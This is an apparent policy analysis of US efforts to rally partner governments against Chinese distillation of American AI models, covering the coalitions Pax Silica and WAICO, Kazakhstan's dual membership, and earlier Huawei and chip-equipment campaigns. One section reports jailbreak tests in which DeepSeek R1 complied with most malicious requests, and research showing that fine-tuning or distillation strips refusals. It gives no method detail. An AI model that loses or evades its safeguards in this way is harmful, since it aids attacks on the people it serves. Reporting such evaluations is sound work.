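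The cable evidently did not frighten Chinese companies into stopping. Anthropic dates the campaign that it attributes to Alibaba from April 22 to June 5, so the campaign began two days before the cable and continued for six weeks after it. (Alibaba was not among the firms named, which makes this a weak test.)

### Do the copies fall short?

The department supported its warning with two factual claims. The first was that a distilled model costs far less than the original and seems to match it "on select benchmarks" but performs worse overall.

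This has good experimental support. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The imitations learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. Human raters found them about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

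DeepSeek's January 2025 demonstration points the same way. One of the models that it trained on R1's answers was a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1's size. DeepSeek reported these scores for the two models, in percent:

| Test | R1 | Distilled 7B model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 49.1 | 22.4 |
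| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 37.6 | 28.3 |

A buyer who saw only the mathematics score would think the small model nearly as good as the large one.

Both experiments used students much smaller than the models that Moonshot or DeepSeek sells, and size accounts for part of the shortfall. A 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in the same way scored 65.2 on the science test, most of the way to R1's score. Large labs also do a great deal of training of their own. Kimi K3, released in July, less than three months after the cable, beat every leading American model in developers' blind comparisons of front-end coding. That result covers only one kind of task, so it does not contradict the department's wording, but it would have undermined any diplomat who had told a ministry in April that Chinese models only looked competitive.

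The claim is therefore roughly right about distillation and less reliable about the models made by companies that distill. A September 2025 evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones on almost every benchmark, most of all in software engineering and cybersecurity. But it compared finished models, so it could not show how much distillation had helped or where it had stopped helping.

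Even if true, the claim weakens the alarm the department wanted to raise. A finance minister who hears that a model costs a fraction as much and does about as well on some tests has a reason to consider using it. For translating forms or summarizing reports, a somewhat worse model may be good enough. The theft also sounds less serious if the copies are inferior.

American officials have since sent mixed messages about how much distillation threatens the American lead. One told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Treasury Secretary Bessent told a Dallas audience in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since copying can bring a follower close without putting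 it ahead. But the first is alarming and the second is reassuring, so a foreign official who hears both may be unsure how worried Washington is.

The claim is more useful as advice to buyers, who should test any model, including an American one, on their own work before trusting its benchmark scores.

### Do they lose their safeguards?

The second claim was that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models and undo mechanisms that keep them "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". This claim gives partners a better reason to worry than the first, since a model that helps with cyberattacks can harm them whether or not it matches the original.

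An American model has two kinds of safeguards. Training teaches it to refuse certain requests, and separate filters on the company's servers screen the traffic. A distiller gets the model's answers but not the filters, and it gets the refusals only if it collects them and trains on them. A lab that wants coding or reasoning examples has good reason to discard refusals. The new model then has whatever safeguards its own developer adds. Safeguards can therefore easily be lost in distillation, but "strip" is the wrong word for not copying them, and "deliberately" needs evidence of intent that the department did not give in the published passages. Anthropic's claim that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards is easier to defend.

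Further training can also damage a model's existing safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that training on ordinary, harmless examples made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more likely to answer harmful requests. A lab could thus unintentionally weaken its own model's refusals by training it on harmless answers from Claude.

Tests of the models are consistent with the claim. In the Commerce Department's evaluation, an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models. But these results do not show that distillation caused the weak safeguards. When researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked several models with 50 harmful prompts in January 2025, they succeeded every time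 with R1 and 96 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model trained by Meta, an American company. The developer's effort on safety seems to matter at least as much as the source of the training data.

The part about ideology is the least likely to persuade partner governments. Axios reported that Kratsios had made the same point in his memo, and the wording echoes President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal procurement. A European diplomat might not accept that American models are neutral. The Commerce Department's testers did find that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries. But Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so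 a Chinese lab that had never queried Claude would also produce a censored model.

### What partner governments did

By the time of the cable, many Western and some Asian governments had already barred their officials from using DeepSeek, mostly over data privacy. Some of the better-known measures came more than nine months before the cable:

| Government | Date | Measure | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
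| Italy | January 2025 | Data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Ban in government agencies | Information security |
| Australia | February 2025 | Removal from government devices | National security |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Suspension of new downloads, lifted in April | Privacy |
| Germany (Berlin's data protection commissioner) | June 2025 | Request that Apple and Google remove the app | Transfer of personal data to China |
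| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban in public administration | Cybersecurity |

These deal with a different problem from distillation, so they don't show support for the American complaint. A privacy regulator worries that an app sends users' data to servers in China. A ministry can avoid that by downloading the open weights and running them on its own machines, and Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release. The complaint about distillation applies to the model wherever it runs, so a government that fully accepted it would have to reject the weights as well as the app.

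Public reporting on the cable describes no restriction that cites distillation. A partner government may have acted quietly, for instance by changing its procurement advice, and the embassies' reports of what officials told them are not public. But a ban that companies had to obey would be hard to hide, and Washington would have had good reason to publicize one adopted because of the cable.

The United States did not set much of an example either. In November 2026 the administration was still considering a rule that would only require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A foreign official could fairly ask why his government should avoid models that American companies were free to use. ABC News noted in September that Kimi K3 was making inroads in the United States.

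### Talking to Beijing directly

On the day of the cable, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry", but added that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. This reply did not rule out discussing particular cases, and the two governments did so in July.

At the Chengdu talks, the American side warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to theft, according to three people cited by AsiaOne. Chinese regulators replied that they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. This is the most encouraging Chinese response on record, though the account of it comes from a single US official, and neither government agency would comment.

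Washington could have tested the offer by handing over a small file on one clear case, such as a reseller with thousands of accounts under false names, and asking for an investigation. There is no public sign that it did. Within days of K3's release on July 16, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot and Bessent threatened sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusations. Public accusations may be useful for other reasons, but they make it harder for a Chinese regulator to act against a national champion without seeming to give in to Washington.

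The same thing happened in September, when the three American security agencies published their advisory. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". She credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". She also called for more cooperation on AI, since Xi Jinping was due in Washington later that month.

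#### The Trump-Xi meetings

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and no reported agreement from those meetings deals with distillation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the first two meetings, in Beijing and Washington: new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to January 10, 2027. The communication was to include a channel for AI-related incidents, agreed at a summit that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes as having no major breakthroughs.

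In a New York speech before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

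The leaders may have discussed copying in private. Trump said they had talked about AI, and official accounts of such meetings leave out a lot. Beijing's account did not mention chip controls, though BIS's new rule took effect that same day. But Trump also wanted Chinese farm purchases, more rare-earth minerals and the release of two detained Americans, and any further complaint would compete with those requests. A mid-level official risks little by pressing the Chinese on fake accounts, but a president who does so must be willing to give up something else or accept a worse meeting. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the trade truce will probably take up much of the time.

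### The "kill switch" talking points

On July 16, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats another worldwide cable about AI, which made the April message harder to deliver. In June the Trump administration had barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company abruptly suspended access to them everywhere. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026) describes a lasting backlash. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight.

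Rubio told diplomats to answer that "there is no government 'magic button'", and that pausing narrow uses or requiring 30 days of testing before a release is not a kill switch. This was a poor answer because the recent June order had covered all foreign users of the affected models, which is not a narrow use. The government had no button of its own, but the service stopped when it gave the order, and the effect on a hospital or bank in Lyon would have been the same. Rubio's wording also made American policy sound stricter than it was, because Trump's executive order of June 2 had asked companies to submit to the 30 days of testing voluntarily.

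The rest of the cable promoted American technology. It told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, which Rubio defined broadly enough to include local rules on content moderation, and to describe building rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources. They were also to say that American companies could build AI infrastructure abroad for other countries to own ("They build it. It's yours."). This reasonably addresses concerns about who owns the data center, but not concerns about the model, because a closed model's weights still belong to the American company. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech* reports that when Reuters asked about the cable, the State Department pointed to an editorial by Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, who called efforts to replace American technology "backward and counterproductive".

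The two cables undermined each other. In April, diplomats warned governments that Chinese models were risky copies. In July, they told the same governments to buy American models and not to build their own, which gave some evidence to anyone who suspected a commercial motive behind the first message. Worse, the June ban had given foreign governments a practical reason to want open-weight models, which Washington cannot turn off once they are downloaded. Many of the best open-weight models come from the Chinese labs named in April. Moonshot released K3 on the day Rubio approved his talking points.

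Open weights do not make a country fully independent. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

The eight Nvidia H200 chips in a server have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, so a government would need at least two such servers to run one copy at a reasonable speed. Washington controls exports of the chips but cannot easily disable those already installed, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 at once.

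Nobody has shown that a particular government chose a Chinese model because of the June ban, or ignored the April cable because of the July one. The damage is to trust, which is hard to measure. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who sympathized with the safety reasons for the ban, told Reuters that the administration's habit of using tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals made the pitch hard to sell. He said European partners feared that Washington could one day use their dependence on American models as an economic weapon. Washington would have answered that fear better by promising continued access, with notice before any cutoff, than by denying that it could cut them off. It could have made that promise through Pax Silica, an existing coalition.

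## Asking partner countries to choose an AI coalition

Governments that ignored the April cable lost nothing. Through Pax Silica, the coalition it leads, Washington can offer benefits to governments that cooperate and withhold them from those that don't. In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter telling partners that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival organization. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter, and the only country in both groups still belonged to both in late October.

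### What Pax Silica's members sign and receive

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in Washington on December 12, 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). They want to make their AI supply chains less dependent on China, including minerals, energy, chips, data centers and models. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, including India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Some news reports give the membership as 35, which is the number of signatories to a separate statement.

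The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding. In the Government of Lithuania's copy, the signatories "affirm", "believe" and "encourage", but do not commit to any specific action by a specific date. They do not mention distillation or rule out joining other groups. They do recognize that they should help one another enforce their own rules for protecting sensitive technologies, which is the passage most relevant to copied models. An American diplomat could cite it when asking for help against resellers of Claude accounts, but a country with no policy against distillation has no such rule of its own to enforce.

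The signatories also say that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This is the closest they come to promising continued access, but the June ban on Anthropic's best models still applied to members. The ban came about two weeks before the second Pax Silica summit opened in Washington.

Members can share in investment opportunities in AI projects, but there have been few so far. Jeffrey Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results after the June summit in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He lists a training program with Stanford University, an industrial zone in the Philippines, and a proposed investment fund with money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala. The State Department has also sought bids for Pax Pass, a project to speed high-value AI goods through ports and customs, starting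 in Panama.

Some of this could help export controls. Bean points out that tracking shipments in real time, as Pax Pass would, could make AI chip rules easier to enforce. The UAE has proposed a system that would show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the Emirati company G42 designed such a system to monitor its own data centers continuously instead of through periodic audits. The UAE wants to keep buying the chips, which if anything makes its offer more believable, because it would lose a lot if it were caught cheating.

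### The June statement and the export program

At the summit on June 25, the United States also gathered signatures for a shorter document that governments could sign without joining Pax Silica. The State Department calls it the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, while Reuters calls it the "AI Opportunity Statement" and Axios the "Declaration on AI Opportunity". It has 35 signatories. Bahrain signed without being a member of the coalition. The statement can also serve as a first step toward membership, as it did for Italy, which signed in June and joined at the end of July.

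The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* supports light regulation, joint research and private investment across borders. In the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy, the signatories also plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" and to promote trusted models, "including both open and closed-source models". They do not promise to avoid Chinese models or organizations.

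The phrase about exporting a stack refers to an American policy that predates Pax Silica. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries where they hope to sell them. A buyer gets a working system from one group of suppliers, which appeals to a ministry that lacks the engineers to assemble one. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help.

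The order requires companies in the program to comply with export controls, so chips in a package may still need a license from BIS. One part of the Commerce Department may therefore be promoting a sale while another decides whether to allow it.

### The letter

On August 14, Reuters reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) that the State Department had drafted a letter warning all 35 signatories of the June statement that joining Beijing's framework would exclude them from the American coalition. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", the department wrote. It called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but a US official told Reuters that the point was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

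This demand goes well beyond what the governments signed, since neither American document contains an exclusivity clause. At least ten of the 35 governments addressed had not signed the declaration whose obligations the drafters were explaining. Washington can still decide whom it invites to meetings and whose projects it finances. But a government that received the letter could truthfully answer that it had broken no promise, and might wonder what other obligations the United States would later read into the text.

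The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether the wording would change. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". By September 10 there was no public evidence that Kazakhstan, the country most concerned, had received such a demand, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). The letter is therefore known only as a leaked draft, and calling it an ultimatum issued by Washington overstates the evidence.

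American officials may have made the same point in person. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service for Central Asia, cites a local report that Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for the region, raised concerns in Astana about the two "mutually exclusive" memberships. It places the visit in late August, but the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the United States Discussed Prospects* (2026) dates Kapur's meeting with the foreign minister to August 12, two days before the leak. If there was only one visit, Kapur would have raised the concerns before the leak.

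China's embassy in Washington answered that politicizing technology would "only stifle global AI advances". A trade scholar quoted in Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" across the world market. The Kazakh embassy did not reply to Reuters.

### China's organization and the country that joined both

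The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its headquarters in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. China had proposed it a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia and all five Central Asian states, along with several African and Latin American countries. Beijing presents it as a place to agree on common standards for safe AI and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years, and Xi Jinping promotes Chinese open-weight models to countries that cannot afford the leading closed ones.

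WAICO deals mainly with rules and training, and Pax Silica with minerals, chips and investment, so "duplicative" describes them poorly. A country could reasonably want both, and Kazakhstan did. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the two American documents on June 25, and the country joined WAICO three weeks later. In late October, Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, by Assel Bitabar.

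Kazakhstan relies on the United States most heavily for chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because the country was waiting for an American export license. The American developer Firebird has signed framework agreements for Data Center Valley in the city of Ekibastuz, where Madiyev expects 100,000 Nvidia processors and a $10 billion investment. Developers built the country's two main Kazakh-language models on open weights from Meta, also an American company.

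China offers money, equipment and attention. During Kazakh President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value above $15 billion, including projects with Huawei. Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the opening of the AI conference there and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general.

The July agreements also covered Data Center Valley, according to The Times of Central Asia, so American and Chinese companies both have plans for the same site. This overlap is a more practical problem for Washington than Kazakhstan's membership in WAICO. Even if Kazakhstan left WAICO, an American official reviewing a license for those 100,000 processors would still want to know which companies will use them.

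Kazakhstan kept working with China after the leak. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that the two countries' academies of sciences agreed on August 18 to build an AI platform for research. Around the start of September, Tokayev told China's Xinhua news agency that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and said his approach was in line with Beijing's, though he may not have had the letter in mind. The American project was moving forward too, as Firebird's Kazakh company signed an initial agreement for a data center on October 2.

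Washington would find it awkward to expel Kazakhstan, which it celebrated in June as Pax Silica's first Central Asian member, largely for its mineral reserves. Reuters describes the purpose of the pressure as starving China of resources, but this is unrealistic for some minerals. China mined 270,000 tons of rare earths in 2025, almost 70 percent of world production, against 51,000 in the United States. The United States depends more on China for these minerals than China does on the United States, and expelling a potential supplier would deepen that dependence. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows the region, told Azattyq Asia that Astana had miscalculated in not expecting American objections, but that the pressure could easily backfire.

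The threat may work better on countries that have not yet joined WAICO. A government that values its place in Pax Silica could decide that a Chinese training program is not worth a dispute with the United States. Outsiders would not see that decision, and the fact that no more countries have joined both groups since August is at best weak evidence that the threat has deterred any.

### The choice as partners see it

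A partner that buys the American package gets the best chips and, in many fields, the best models, but Washington can change the terms. The June order showed this for models, and BIS's November rule showed it for chips. BIS imposed new license requirements on Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, at the same time as on Indonesia and Brazil, founding members of WAICO. BIS was concerned about where the chips might end up, which is a reasonable basis for licensing. But a government deciding whether to join Pax Silica will notice that membership did not exempt Singapore from the new requirements.

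Chinese open-weight models are cheaper than American ones, and nobody can take back a copy that a government ministry has already downloaded. But the ministry still needs chips to run the model and has no guarantee of getting the next version. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, so future versions may be harder to get. A ministry that also accepts Chinese servers and cloud services depends on Chinese suppliers to keep them running.

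Partner countries would rather use both American and Chinese AI. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, told a Tashkent forum in August that American companies offered cutting-edge chips and models, that China offered much cheaper open-source models, and that "we would like to have access to both". This is technically easy because Chinese open-weight models run well on Nvidia chips.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, thinks that countries seeking independence from American technology are making a mistake. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that in the week of the June summit he called digital sovereignty, the push for homegrown AI infrastructure, "synchronized mediocrity". He favors "innovation sovereignty", built on trusted partners' technology. He is right that most countries would waste money building a frontier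 model from scratch, but they can reduce their dependence without doing so by keeping an open-weight model ready for services that must not stop. Kazakhstan's use of Meta's weights shows that the backup model could even be American.

The European Union signed the Pax Silica Declaration that same week without giving up on tech sovereignty, the idea Helberg was attacking. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty", and that it had just adopted a package of laws and plans for that purpose, including a second Chips Act. The Commission evidently saw membership as one of several sources of supply.

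Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, took a similar line more diplomatically. He told Axios that his country, whose government has invested heavily in American AI, wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He warned that America's position depended on its technology being used around the world, and said it was "too early to tell" what the order against Anthropic would mean for that.

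Three former US officials were blunter at a panel in Washington that week. Daniel Remler, once a technology adviser at the State Department, said that the order had left the whole industry "kind of frozen in place" while China moved as fast as it could. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected that much of the world would now "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models. Emily Weinstein, formerly of the Commerce Department, worried more about the infrastructure that comes with the models. China often supplies it free or at much lower cost, she said, and developing countries could end up with a "Huawei model on steroids", reliant on systems that do not work with American ones.

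They spoke before access to the models returned on July 1, so Remler's description was soon out of date. The reasoning behind Khan's prediction has held up better, because buyers now know that a cutoff can happen. Weinstein's concern is the best argument for the export program. A country can easily replace a free Chinese model with a better one, but not a national data center with Chinese equipment. A subsidized American package could win the data center contract before it goes to Huawei.

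### Why exclusion does not stop copying

Whether Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO does not affect a Chinese lab's ability to distill Claude, which depends on accounts, prompts and chips. The lab could keep sending prompts through resellers even if every member of Pax Silica refused to join WAICO. In the passages that Reuters published, the State Department did not ask partners to stop using Chinese models, so a country could leave WAICO to satisfy Washington and still run Kimi K3 in every ministry.

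Partner countries would find it hard to meet the stronger demand of keeping Chinese models out. A government can control what its own offices buy, but developers and companies can download open weights from anywhere. Mustafa Bilal makes this point in Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026), arguing that models are much harder to control than hardware across a whole national ecosystem.

If the coalition did shrink the foreign market for Chinese models, the labs would lose some income from paid access and business customers, and so have less to spend on chips and engineers. They would lose less than a company that sells only closed models, because people who run downloaded weights on their own machines often pay the developer nothing. They would also keep their home market. The lost income would hardly affect distillation, because it is one of the cheapest things a lab does.

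Pax Silica could do more against copying if Washington instead asked its members to check who is renting advanced chips and to investigate companies that resell American accounts. Several members are well placed to do this because they host large data centers or are major trading hubs. The UAE has already volunteered to do some of the checks on chip renters. A government like Kazakhstan's would find both requests easier to accept because neither requires it to break with China.

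## Earlier campaigns over Huawei and chipmaking machines

Before Washington asked its partners for support on AI models, it asked them to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their mobile networks and to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips. Both campaigns partly succeeded. The best-documented case is Britain's decision on Huawei. Requests and threats failed for about a year, and then a change in American export law brought Washington most of what it wanted within two months.

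### The threat to stop sharing intelligence

Huawei sold good, cheap equipment for 5G mobile networks. American officials feared that Beijing could use it to spy on the networks or disrupt them, and from 2018 they urged allies to ban it entirely. In February 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that the United States could not share information with countries that put Huawei in critical systems, according to RNZ's *US won't partner with countries that use Huawei systems* (2019). The next month the American ambassador in Berlin made a similar threat in a letter to Germany's economics minister, as Dobush reported in *U.S. Tells Germany to Drop Huawei* (2019). Britain and Germany had both rebuffed the campaign by the time Pompeo repeated his warning after a NATO meeting in April, according to BNN Bloomberg.

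On January 28, 2020, Britain announced that operators could use Huawei equipment in up to 35 percent of the access network, which includes the antennas and base stations, but had to keep it out of the core, which handles the most sensitive functions. Seal and Morales (2020) described the decision as a refusal of a long-running American request. In the *Foreign Secretary's statement on Huawei*, Dominic Raab told Parliament that Britain had only three major suppliers for key parts of its networks. He also said that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had confirmed that the design of public networks had nothing to do with how Britain shared classified data.

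That left the threat with little technical basis, and Washington did not carry it out. The Asset reported that Pompeo visited London soon afterwards and said intelligence sharing would continue. The United States also depends on British intelligence, so ending the sharing would have hurt both sides.

Another weakness of the American argument was that British security officials thought they could manage the risk from Huawei's products, which a center in Banbury had been examining under their direction since 2010. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020), Washington caused disagreement by presenting the issue as a technical one when experts on the two sides had reached different conclusions. The State Department should expect allies with their own experts to check its claim that distilled models lack safeguards.

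### The chip rule and the British reversal

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, with limited effect. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the listing generally did not reach foreign-made products with 25 percent or less American content. Huawei had also stockpiled parts, and its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could design replacements for many of the American components it lost access to.

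HiSilicon still needed American design software, and the foreign factories that made its chips used American equipment. On May 15, 2020, BIS therefore amended the foreign direct product rule, its control on certain foreign-made goods. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the amended rule covered chip designs that Huawei produced with certain American software or technology, and chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs on certain American equipment. The share of American content no longer mattered. A factory in Taiwan would need an American license to deliver Huawei-designed chips to Huawei.

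The NCSC reviewed its advice and found that the new rule undermined the British safeguards. The Banbury center belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the rule might prevent Huawei from sending the center the designs and equipment it was supposed to inspect. Moving the center into a separate company might solve that problem, but the equipment would also change. Huawei could fit other companies' processors into products designed around its own, which the NCSC considered risky given Huawei's record in software engineering. Or it could try to make chips without American technology, a "Herculean task" that would normally take decades and would leave inspectors with equipment built using unknown tools. The NCSC also expected Washington to keep tightening the rule until it worked.

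On July 14, 2020, the UK government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the decision to the new US sanctions and the NCSC's review of them. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, gave a parliamentary committee the same explanation a week later.

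#### Which cause did most?

Ministers had an obvious reason to prefer a technical explanation, which spared them from admitting that they had given in to President Trump. Trump claimed the credit ("I did this myself, for the most part"). The Taipei Times (2020) carried an Observer report that British officials had privately told Huawei that geopolitics played a part, and had given the company the impression that they might reconsider if Trump lost the election. But the officials also had a reason to tell Huawei this, because blaming Washington could soften Beijing's reaction.

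The Council on Foreign Relations counted Britain's reversal on Huawei as a win for the White House after "pressure and threats". *UK's Huawei ban opens new front in US-China trade war* (Barber, 2020) also attributed it partly to China's crackdown in Hong Kong. Conservative members of Parliament had also been attacking the January decision.

The sanctions probably did more than the threats to change Britain's position. The threats were already a year old when Britain rejected the American request in January, and Pompeo had since withdrawn the main one. The sanctions rule was new, and the NCSC could explain step by step why it made Huawei's future equipment harder to trust. The Defence Committee, which thought the government should have acted earlier to protect its alliances, also concluded that the technical effects of the sanctions were the deciding factor.

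Politics probably affected how far the government went. The NCSC had found that the rule did not affect the maintenance of equipment already in place. It worried that later sanctions might, but that was a better reason to stop buying equipment than to remove what was already installed. Doing both would have helped the government satisfy Washington and its own backbenchers.

### Germany, and the cost of removal

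Germany faced the same threats and the same chip rule but did not follow Britain. Its government did not reach an agreement with the mobile operators until July 2024. The contracts require the operators to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their core networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the critical functions of the two companies' network management systems by the end of 2029 (German Federal Ministry of the Interior, 2024). heise online's *German 5G networks* explains that the antennas can stay because the compromise does not treat them as critical. RCR Wireless (2024) noted that Germany had avoided a full ban despite continued American pressure.

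The chip rule was therefore not enough by itself. Britain had built its policy around inspecting Huawei's equipment at the Banbury center, and the rule interfered with those inspections. Germany did not depend on the center. German officials at first pushed for complete removal by 2026, but the operators warned of higher costs and worse service, and the government faced possible claims for damages.

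Removal is expensive once a network is running. Dowden (2020), in *2020 Statement on Huawei*, gave these figures for Britain:

| Decision | Added cost | Added delay to 5G |
|---|---|---|
| January cap and exclusion from the core | up to £1 billion | 1 year |
| Ban on new purchases | up to £500 million | 1 year |
| Removal by 2027 | hundreds of millions of pounds | further delay |
| Total | up to £2 billion | 2 to 3 years |

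The January compromise accounted for half of the maximum cost, so even the decision that disappointed Washington was expensive. The United States itself needed a $5 billion program to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, mostly at small rural carriers, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

The European Union is now having the same argument on a larger scale. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed giving mobile operators 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers. Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors* reports that a study commissioned by seven operators gave a central estimate of €35 billion. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, reports that the study's upper figure is roughly three times what the Commission had suggested. The operators gain from a high estimate, but governments are concerned enough to have asked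 for a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

### Why Washington needed the Dutch and the Japanese

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, made the processor for Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 phone without EUV. ASML also dominates the market for immersion machines, and Japan's Nikon is the only other major supplier, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make equipment for other steps in chipmaking.

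American companies also make essential chipmaking equipment, and Washington restricted their sales to China in October 2022. If the Dutch and the Japanese kept selling, Chinese factories could still get the lithography machines and replace some American tools with Japanese ones. American companies would lose business, and the restrictions would hurt China less than Washington intended.

The Dutch government had already kept EUV machines out of China under American pressure. In January 2023, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in Washington to restrict more equipment, but did not publish the terms. In March, the Dutch trade minister told parliament in a letter that exporters would need licenses for some DUV machines. Japan had not yet announced anything, according to TechYes. Japan's rules took effect in July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rules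 took effect in September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines. Neither government named China in its rules.

The Dutch and Japanese had reason to be cautious. Days after the Dutch published their export controls, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the Dutch and Japanese steps as significant and often discreet, shaped partly by American pressure and partly by a wish to limit Chinese retaliation.

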